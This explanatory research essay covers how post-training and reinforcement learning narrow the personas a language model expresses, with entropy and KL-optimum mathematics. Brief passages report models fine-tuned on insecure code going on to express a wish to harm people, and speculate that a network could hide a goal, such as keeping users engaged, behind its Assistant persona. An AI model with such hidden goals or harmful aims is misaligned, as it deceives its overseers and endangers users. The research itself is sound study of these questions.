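# How reinforcement learning fine-tuning narrows the range of personas a language model expresses, and how to measure it

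## Base models, fine-tuning and personas

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the input and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict a very large collection of documents, most of them written by people, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, some of it using reinforcement learning, and it turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

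A base model continues a sermon, a bug report or a quarrel between teenagers in the manner of whoever seems to be writing. A post-trained model can do some of that on request, but by default it answers nearly everything as a single persona, the Assistant, which is polite, well-informed and helpful. Researchers use "persona" to mean the traits, views and manner that make text read as coming from one kind of speaker. A model's persona range is the set of personas it expresses and the probability of each. Post-training appears to narrow that range, and the narrowing is usually attributed to reinforcement learning.

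*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, includes a simple example of the difference between base and post-trained models. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

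The term "base model" is used slightly more loosely than it once was, and can now include models that have already been trained on instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are all public. Late in pretraining, instructions and worked reasoning were deliberately added to the data to prepare the models for fine-tuning. Because such a base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, comparing it with its fine-tuned version probably understates how far the fine-tuned version has moved from plain web text.

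### Predicting text by many authors

Inferring who is writing helps a base model predict what comes next, even though its training objective doesn't refer to authors. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed that a network learns to make this inference without being trained to do so explicitly. The experiment used a toy encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels.

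Of the articles that the trained network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the rest only an O-type author. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also control the type. When he started the network from its average state on A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. The beliefs expressed within each article are mostly consistent, although the network as a whole has no consistent beliefs about this world.

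Real text has no such clean types, but inferring the writer's beliefs still helps a model predict it. If a model has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a plausible next clause depends on what else a person who believes this would believe. Andreas also cites Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. The inference often fails. In one GPT-3 sample in Andreas's paper, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also says their mother always made it for them as a child. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and Liang, 2021) had already formalised the argument for idealised documents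 that each have one hidden concept running through them. A model has to infer that concept to continue the document coherently.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea as a formula:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the context so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the state of the unseen speaker. The probability of the next utterance is the average of each possible speaker's probability of writing it, weighted by how likely that speaker is in that context.

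A worker who walked out, a manager who stayed in the office and a worker's child could all continue the prompt "What I remember most about the strike is". If, to use invented numbers, the prompt makes these speakers 50%, 30% and 20% likely, and they would go on with "the cold" with probability 0.4, 0.05 and 0.1, the model should give "the cold" a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.235. Adding "As plant manager," to the start of the prompt moves nearly all the weight to the manager, so the probability of "the cold" drops towards 0.05. Without that addition, ten samples would give a mixture of workers, managers and children. Each sampled token adds information about the speaker, as Andreas notes, and the model does not choose a speaker in advance.

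Pretraining pushes a model towards this mixture because it minimises −log p(u | c), averaged over text that people wrote. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the distribution of human text to the model's own. This divergence becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to something people write, so a model that ignores a whole class of speakers has a high loss. If the corpus were representative and training ran to its limit, the model's distribution would match the human one.

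No real model reaches that limit. The formula is also an identity of probability theory, and anyone can write any distribution as a mixture over something. It describes what a base model's output should look like, but it doesn't show that the network contains anything corresponding to z. Evidence that it does has to come from experiments like the toy encyclopedia.

Kang and colleagues include passing emotions and goals in z, as well as character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more narrowly, as the latent characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because what they write depends on the situation as well as the person.

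Kang and colleagues describe the suspected effect of post-training as the personality part of z becoming largely independent of the context c. The weight p(z | c) stays on the same character whoever the context suggests is speaking, and only things like the current goal still vary. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a fine-tuned model will generally talk like a pirate if a developer instructs it to. But it is a reasonable first hypothesis about the model's default behavior.

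### From base model to assistant

The usual order of post-training has three stages, and they differ in what the model learns from.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses token by token, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. A fixed template marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. Developers normally leave the user's words out of the loss, so the model learns to produce only the assistant's side of the conversation. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples by Lambert's account, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

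The next stage, preference optimisation, uses comparisons as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that outputs a score. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty, weighted by the KL coefficient β, limits how far the model moves from the starting model, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Unlike SFT, this stage scores whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid.

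Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF, but no reward model or sampling. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. DPO aims at the same objective as RLHF and often replaces it, but it is not reinforcement learning. This distinction matters when trying to isolate the effects of reinforcement learning.

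In the third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and the reward depends on whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, rather than on human preferences. The reward does not assess tone or opinion, but RLVR can still change both.

Developers do not always follow this order. DeepSeek R1, which made RLVR famous, was trained with a small round of SFT, large-scale reinforcement learning, more SFT, and then a mixed round of reinforcement learning. In 2026, several laboratories train separate specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all on text that the final model generates. It is nearly impossible for outside researchers to attribute a change in such a model to a single stage. For Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues released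 the version produced by each stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR), as well as versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) could therefore compare 13 of these versions to see where diversity is lost.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, February 2026) proposes an account of how these stages change the mixture. On this account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, real and fictional. At first, the network's predictions for a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" are spread over many characters the Assistant could be, such as a helpful, rude or manipulative one, or perhaps a robot from a film. Each training example then serves as evidence about which character the Assistant is. If the Assistant gives response y to prompt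 x in the example, the characters who would have said y to x gain weight and the others lose it. In the notation above, post-training updates p(z | c) for the Assistant's side of the conversation.

The selection view explains some otherwise odd results. Models fine-tuned to insert security holes into code also began to express a wish to harm people. This is expected, since a coder who inserts holes unasked is more likely to be malicious than the average coder. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same responses are no longer evidence of malice, and the broad change does not appear. Marks and colleagues also cite work on the networks' internals, including a direction of activity, the "Assistant Axis", that base models already have.

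Minder and colleagues tested a related prediction, that the Assistant inherits its values from characters in the pretraining data. They inserted first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents of models with up to 3 billion parameters, then gave all versions the same supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on the reflections from the start followed the intended principles better than models trained on them only near the end of pretraining. The benefit shrank when the fine-tuning data did not match the persona in the reflections. These results fit well with the idea that fine-tuning selects a persona learned in pretraining, although the models are small and the standard training recipe had no reinforcement learning stage.

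If the account is right, narrowing does not require a reward. Training on any large, consistent set of examples, including supervised fine-tuning, would make one sort of character more likely. The other characters would become less likely in the Assistant's turn but would remain in the network. Marks and colleagues say explicitly that the result is still a distribution over characters, and that the prompt can shift it further.

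They leave open how much of a model's behaviour this covers, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. In between, the network might learn a simple mechanism for switching between personas, which could serve a goal that none of the personas has, such as keeping users engaged. They consider the strictest version of their idea, that fine-tuning is nothing but updating on evidence, somewhat too strong.

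In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice. The message promised either a dice problem or a request for help poisoning a city's water, depending on a coin flip, and the model finished the user's sentence. It made the coin land on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time, whereas its base model typically split such flips about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text, which would not happen if post-training only updated the model's picture of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues did not find that treating post-training as an update about one character became a weaker guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could as training scales further.

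### Where the worry began

They credit the basic picture to others, including janus, a pseudonymous researcher who described base models as simulators in 2022. In this view, a prompt is consistent with many possible worlds, and each sample continues in a different one. In November of that year, janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned relative, in *Mysteries of mode collapse* and reported that text-davinci-002 no longer behaved this way.

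When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer to the question, often with more than 99% probability on each successive token. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly with a slight lean to 42. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, it tended to return to the same ending, sometimes word for word. To describe this behaviour, janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from a known fault of image generators. It now means that a model's outputs are concentrated on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable.

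The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF", which was wrong. In a correction at the top of the post, janus reports that several credible sources said text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. janus also publicised the error in a separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, where a commenter shared a description of the training method that OpenAI had just released. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It used RLHF for a later model, text-davinci-003.

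The correction does not fully rule out reinforcement learning as a cause. Another commenter reported Jan Leike of OpenAI as saying that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, the supervised stage may have copied their tendencies, but nobody outside OpenAI could check. The original post also includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano about an OpenAI model that reinforcement learning had pushed too far towards positive sentiment, and which steered every story it was given to a wedding party. However, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reported that text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than RLHF models did, and that some RLHF models gave more varied output than base models.

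The best-known early case of narrowing attributed to reinforcement learning was therefore caused by supervised fine-tuning. Concern about narrowing still grew after that mistake was corrected. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short note by the essayist Gwern, argues that models also lose the ability to simulate diverse populations, which matters to social scientists who use them as stand-ins for survey respondents. It also argues that the problem persists because each answer looks fine by itself, and the sameness shows only across many answers.

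A model might have a favourite random number, give a stock reply to odd questions, or imitate a population poorly. These are different failures, and a model might have one without the others, so it is unclear what exactly has narrowed. It is also unclear whether a narrower range helps by making a model easier to predict and oversee.

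## What exactly can become narrower

Most claims that a model has narrowed concern one of four quantities.

The *spread of the default* is how widely a model distributes probability over personas when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. For example, if a researcher asks a model "What should I do about my noisy neighbour?" in a hundred fresh conversations, the spread is the mix of people who seem to be answering. *Reach* is the set of personas the model can express on request. *Variation within a persona* is how much answers differ while the speaker stays the same, as when someone tells a story twice in different words. *Stability* is how well a persona lasts over a conversation.

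Earlier work separates a model's default behavior from what it does on request. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes distributional pluralism, where a model's answers match the mix of answers in some population, from steerable pluralism, where a model faithfully reflects a perspective when told to. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls the corresponding failures default collapse and steerability loss, and points out that neither implies the other.

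The *Roadmap* also defines Overton pluralism, where a model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, possibly within a single response. This is a poor measure of persona range, since a single persona can describe both sides of a dispute. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on contested yes-or-no questions, with five samples per question. Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model's answers more often presented both sides, but the five answers to a question resembled each other more.

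The four quantities can vary independently. A base model usually has a wide default spread, but it can't reliably follow an instruction to be a particular person, as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Chameleon's Limit*. Kang and colleagues report that a long first-person backstory works better. Reach thus depends on the prompting method, and any figure for it should state the method used and how good an imitation has to be to count.

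A base model can also start with a different speaker in each sample and keep that speaker for the whole document, while an assistant model can start with the same persona every time and then drift from it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to one direction in a model's internal activity, and found that a model's position along this direction is not very stable. Users can deliberately push a model away from the Assistant end, and some ordinary conversations also move it away without anyone intending to.

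### Splitting the entropy of answers

Entropy, written H, measures how unpredictable something is. It equals −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, so a fair coin flip has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. If x is the prompt, Y the answer and Z the persona giving it, then

H(Y | x) = I(Y; Z | x) + H(Y | Z, x)

The left side is the entropy of the answers. H(Y | Z, x) is the average entropy that remains once the persona is known, which is variation within a persona. The mutual information, I(Y; Z | x), is how much knowing the persona reduces the entropy, so it is the part due to differences between personas.

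The identity follows from the definition of mutual information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) calls it mathematically trivial but asks whether its terms are good measures of the kinds of uncertainty people use them for. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) applies the same split to language models, with clarifications of an ambiguous prompt in place of personas.

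Suppose two models answer the question "Should the town build the bypass?" Model A has two equally likely personas. One always replies "Yes, build it" and the other always replies "No, leave it". Model B has one persona, which replies "Yes, build it" half the time and "Yes, it should go ahead" the other half. Both models have an answer entropy of 1 bit. In Model A the whole bit comes from which persona answers, so I(Y; Z | x) = 1 and H(Y | Z, x) = 0. In Model B these values are reversed. A score based only on how often each answer occurs is the same for both models.

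Grouping answers by meaning would handle this case, because Model B's two replies mean the same thing, but it doesn't solve the general problem. If the question is "Name a fruit", one persona that picks apple or pear at random has the same entropy as two personas, one that always picks apple and one that always picks pear, even after grouping.

Answer entropy can also stay constant while its parts change. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two equally likely personas say "apple" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The answer entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.53 comes from the persona and 0.47 from variation within each. If fine-tuning makes each persona always give its preferred answer, the entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from the persona. If fine-tuning instead gives the persona that prefers "apple" 95% of the weight and changes nothing else, the entropy falls to 0.58 bits and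 the persona's part to 0.12. Dierking and colleagues prove a related result about training. If developers add a limit to RLHF on how far the mix of perspectives may move from a chosen target, the optimal model changes how often each perspective appears but keeps the same distribution of answers within each one.

I(Y; Z | x) only measures persona differences that affect the answer to prompt x. A preacher and a plumber both say that 7 × 8 is 56, so a test of only arithmetic questions would show no persona spread in any model.

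Psychologists face the same problem and handle it by asking each person twice. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, applied this to models, using human data in which participants chose a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", on two occasions. Each person's two choices were closer to each other than to other people's, which indicates real individual differences. The paper's diversity score averages the absolute gaps between individual and population variation. No model reached the human score, and preference-trained versions generally scored no higher than their counterparts without that training. However, noise alone can raise the score, and unrelated or scrambled text at the start of the prompt raised diversity more than descriptions of people did.

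Their other experiment shows the difference more clearly. Simulated subjects judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The subjects agreed with each other no more than people do, yet a clustering model mostly found only one underlying set of concepts among them. Their answers varied a good deal without reflecting different points of view.

Xiao and colleagues measured something similar by having models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 assigned personas. In Qwen3-4B, differences between personas accounted for 51% of the variation in linguistic features, although the introductions followed rigid templates. In MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role play, the figure was 17%, so two introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas. MiniMax-M2-Her also wrote the most complex introductions of any model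 tested, so anyone who measured only the text would judge it the most varied.

### Hard cases

A model's answers may vary only because it makes mistakes. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended coding tasks and counted how many ran without errors and behaved differently from one another. Base models looked more diverse on a standard measure of similarity between programs, but preference-tuned models produced more distinct working programs because far more of their programs worked. Among working programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for Llama-3-8B, where the base version was 3.15 times as diverse as the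 fine-tuned version, which scored 5.95 times as high on quality.

Random slips count as variation within a persona, so removing them doesn't narrow the persona range. But consistent errors can be part of a persona. Someone who thinks the Earth is 6,000 years old will get many geology questions wrong in the same direction, and a model that no longer speaks as that person has lost a persona as well as some errors. This loss wouldn't show up in a count of correct answers.

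A model that always answers as the Assistant by default, but plays any role well when asked, has almost no default spread and full reach. A novelist who asks it to voice characters would hardly notice a restriction, but a social scientist who samples it without instructions, hoping for a cross-section of the public, would keep getting answers from the same persona. Tests of default spread can't distinguish this model from one that can no longer play other roles, so a claim about narrowing needs measurements of both spread and reach.

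Playing every role as a stereotype is harder to classify, because it can keep the persona's part of the entropy high. If every conservative character gives the same conservative answer, the persona predicts the answer perfectly. Xiao and colleagues found signs of stereotyping when they assigned personas high or low levels of personality traits. In every model that followed the assignments closely, the high and low groups differed by more than 6 standard deviations on average, and in Qwen3-32B by 13.7. They compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary human groups, but those groups are not chosen for being high or low in the trait, so the comparison overstates how much the models exaggerate. For a normally distributed trait measured without error, the top and bottom thirds of a population would differ by about 4 standard deviations, which is still less than the differences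 in these models.

Stereotyping also reduces the number of distinct people a model can play. Averaged over the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, self-introductions mentioned the assigned gender 89% of the time but the assigned social class only 23%. If class has no effect on a model's text, a reader can't distinguish two personas that differ only in class. A measure of reach should count only the personas that a reader could tell apart, and check that each varies about as much as a real person would.

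The last case is a persona that changes with the situation. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products by default and should switch when it learns that the user is vegan. If a persona is a set of lasting traits, as Minder and colleagues define it, this assistant keeps the same persona and is only responding to new information. But a model might have a different persona for each situation, such as a stern one for legal questions and a playful one for party games. Such a model would have no default spread on any single prompt but a wide spread across prompts. If X stands for the prompt as it varies, H(Z) = I(Z; X) + H(Z | X), and averaging scores prompt by prompt captures only H(Z | X). Stability is also harder to measure in this case, because someone has to judge which changes of persona a conversation called for before counting the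 rest as drift.

### Inferring the persona

Nobody observes Z directly, but answers to several questions can reveal it. The fruit example shows that answers to a single question aren't enough. If the people who say "apple" also tend to prefer red and distrust banks, that is some evidence of a common speaker. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) makes this point about artificial survey data, where a model can match the human answers to every question separately and still combine them into implausible respondents.

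*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) builds on a theorem by Kruskal that gives conditions for such an inference. Suppose a population has a fixed number of hidden classes, and within each class the answers to three questions are independent. If the classes differ enough, the joint frequencies of the three answers determine the size of each class and how its members answer. Independence is doubtful when a language model answers all three questions in one conversation, because it reads its earlier answers and may copy their wording.

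One remedy is to let the model write an opening passage, then ask each question in a separate continuation of it. The passage needs to be long because, as Kang and colleagues note, a short list of traits fits many people, so separate runs from the same description can produce people who contradict each other without any error by the model. How much variation is between personas, rather than within one, therefore depends on how finely a researcher defines a persona. If every possible answer counted as a separate persona, all the entropy would come from the persona, so the definition has to require traits that persist.

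Researchers use three main stand-ins for Z, and each requires an assumption. Using trait questionnaires requires assuming that answers reflect the speaker more than the prompt's wording. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) offers a way to check this. It crosses variants of the prompt's components to produce 3,125 versions for each question, then calculates how much of the variation each component explains, including rewordings of a single persona description. Wording can have a large effect. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, and another model estimated the probability of a monetary remedy. Persona effects that held across both models' rewrites explained about 1.6% of the variation in estimates for the same complaint, while systematic differences between the two rewriting models explained 47%.

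Judged stance uses another language model to decide which perspective an answer expresses. This assumes that the judge is accurate and that answers with the same stance come from similar speakers, although very different people may agree on an issue. Measuring internal activations requires no judge, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing before and after fine-tuning. That assumption may not hold. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that the directions that tracked uncertainty in a base model reading web text were almost unrelated to those in its fine-tuned version writing its own replies.

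### Could it be mere entropy loss?

A sceptic can accept that fine-tuned models give less varied answers and deny that personas have anything to do with it. On this rival hypothesis, fine-tuning just makes likely outputs more likely. Its simplest form is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^α, with α > 1

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found that sampling approximately from a base model sharpened in this way, with no further training, matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions.

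Sharpening can also look like persona selection. In the earlier example about the strike, the speaker was a worker, manager or child with probability 50%, 30% and 20%. If each speaker always gave the same answer, and no two speakers shared an answer, sharpening with α = 4 would change these probabilities to 87%, 11% and 2%. Sharpening can also make a less common persona the most common one. Suppose one speaker has 60% of the probability, spread evenly over ten phrasings, and another has 40% on a single stock reply. With α = 2, the stock reply rises to 82%. A fall in default spread, or even a change in which persona is most common, therefore doesn't refute the rival hypothesis.

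Sharpening cannot change the order of individual answers, however, and it treats all contexts alike. A good test would sharpen the base model until its answer entropy matched the fine-tuned model's, then give both the same long questionnaire many times. If their answers had the same frequencies and the same correlations across questions, entropy loss would be enough to explain the narrowing. If the persona account is right, the fine-tuned model will differ in a coherent set of traits, which will also appear on topics absent from training, and it will give some answers that the base model ranked low. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to expect this. It proposes that models group agents with common features, and so can extend an agent's behaviour to contexts where the training data never showed it.

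Existing evidence suggests that sharpening is not uniform. G. and Lindsey found that fine-tuned models had much lower entropy in the Assistant's turns than in the user's. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, entropy was lower still when the model read its own text, and lowest when it had both written and read the text in its default persona. The base model showed little of this pattern on the same texts. But a model could learn to be more confident in one role without that role having any particular traits. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was.

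The security-hole experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss are harder for the sceptic to explain, because sharpening a base model's usual answers would not make it express a wish to harm people. The experiments show that fine-tuning can change several traits together, but they do not show that ordinary post-training narrows models this way.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a comparable test on reasoning problems. Raising the trained model's temperature to restore its original entropy left most of the gains from reinforcement learning intact. On problems where the starting model's most common answer was wrong, sharpening would have made that answer more common. Training instead raised accuracy without making it more common. Training also produced mild sharpening, so both explanations can be partly right.

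*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) has the closest design for personas. It varies 57 attributes of a described person one at a time, at the base, SFT, DPO and final stages, and checks how well a single scaling factor describes the changes in all their effects. If one factor fits, fine-tuning strengthens or weakens every persona effect by the same proportion, without favouring any kind of person. Because the prompts name the attributes, this design tests which personas the model can reach when prompted. Testing its default persona would require the same comparison on answers to prompts that describe nobody.

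## Why optimising for reward concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning can make a persona more probable because that persona earns more reward, whereas sharpening alone would only favour personas that were already common. For the standard objective, simple algebra gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model would have, so we can separate narrowing caused by the objective from narrowing caused by imperfect training.

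### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) the probability after training and r(y) the reward. The starting model is usually the product of SFT, though some developers start from the base model. The objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

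Logarithms here are natural. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, C, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / C

Substituting this back in gives

J(π) = β log C − β KL(π ‖ π*)

C doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. π* is therefore the only optimal model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to treat reinforcement learning as matching a target distribution. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

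C cancels when two answers, a and b, are compared:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

Suppose two personas each start with 50% of the probability, and every answer from one earns 0.1 more reward than every answer from the other. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities becomes e, about 2.7, so the split is 73:27. If the raters' judgement stays the same but β is 0.02, the ratio becomes e⁵, about 148, and the split is 99.3:0.7.

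If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the personas keep their starting ratio at any β. Narrowing between them at the optimum therefore requires a difference in reward. Training with equal rewards also won't correct an existing imbalance, so a 95:5 split stays at 95:5.

A large enough difference in reward can also reverse which persona is more likely. A persona that starts at 1% and earns 0.1 more reward than one that starts at 99% becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 0.022. Sharpening, by contrast, keeps individual answers in their original order of probability.

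A real persona's reward varies from answer to answer, so its probability at the optimum is proportional to its starting probability times the average of exp(r(y)/β) over its answers. In RLVR, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose two equally likely personas solve a problem 60% and 50% of the time. Their average rewards differ by 0.1, as before, but the split never goes beyond 55:45, however small β is. When β is small, the optimal model drops the wrong answers of both personas but keeps the personas almost equally likely. However, a real network shares its parameters across problems, and making the more accurate persona more likely everywhere may be easier than correcting each mistake, so RLVR could act partly as a filter on style.

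### Where the reward gaps come from

Human preferences produce gaps even when nobody regards the less popular answer as bad. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what RLHF does when raters disagree. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the probability that a rater prefers a to b equal to 1 / (1 + exp[r(b) − r(a)]). If a share p of raters choose a, the fitted gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. In the optimum above, this multiplies the starting ratio by

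[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01, even a slim majority produces a large skew. If 51% of raters prefer a warm persona to a blunt one, and the two start out equally likely, the optimal model uses the warm one 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

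The formula also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of disagreement. An 80:20 result could mean that a fifth of the public wants the other persona, or that everyone slightly prefers the first and sometimes picks the other by mistake. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the dataset they use, and that much of this may be noise. If so, some amplification is useful because it works like a majority vote. This is a good defence of amplification when the question has a right answer, but a weaker one when raters simply like different personas.

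Slocum and colleagues attribute the amplification to the KL penalty, which is slightly confusing because a stronger penalty amplifies less. The penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a deduction for answers that were unlikely under the starting model. Both have the weight β, so a developer who lowers β to let the model move away from its starting point also lowers the entropy bonus. Their method gives each part its own weight. With an entropy weight of 1, the optimum reproduces the raters' shares, apart from a factor for the starting model. They don't recommend going that far in practice, because quality begins to fall.

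Another source of gaps is the raters' taste for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like things they have met before. They model the reward as true quality plus a weight w times the log-probability of the text under a base model. If several answers are equally good, the optimum among them is

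π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + w/β)

when the base model is also the starting model. This is the sharpening formula from the sceptic's hypothesis, with α = 1 + w/β. Preference training could thus produce pure sharpening, without any flaw in the algorithm, if raters prefer whatever is already common.

To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate both correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still found the more probable one more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates w at 0.57 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using those from the GLM 4.5 base model.

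These estimates use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they can go straight into the exponent only for one-token answers. Using them that way for longer answers would give an exponent of 6.7 or more at β = 0.1, but the effect at ordinary settings, though real, is much smaller than that suggests. For example, suppose two long answers have equal length and quality but differ by 0.1 in log-probability per token. With w = 0.57, the reward gap is 0.057, which changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 1.8 at β = 0.1, or about 300 at β = 0.01.

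The comparison also controls only for correctness. Raters may prefer probable text because it is clearer or better organised, which wouldn't be a bias. But the gap has the same effect on narrowing whatever the raters' reasons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more preferences of the same kind wouldn't remove the gap.

### Why training can go past the optimum

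*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving a single number in all but one run, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so much of this collapse must have come from the training process.

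One likely cause is that the updates favour whatever the model already samples often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that chooses directly among a few outcomes and has no KL penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

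Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer has the other 50%. Both right answers earn the same amount above the average reward, but the first one's update is 1.5 times as large because the model produces it 1.5 times as often. If we follow the equation forward, the split between the right answers goes from 60:40 to about 82:18 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%.

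Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal is too strong. If every outcome earns the same reward, every aᵢ is zero and the probabilities don't change, so the drift occurs only when some outcomes earn less than others. It also slows as those worse outcomes disappear. A KL penalty, which their equation leaves out, counteracts the drift.

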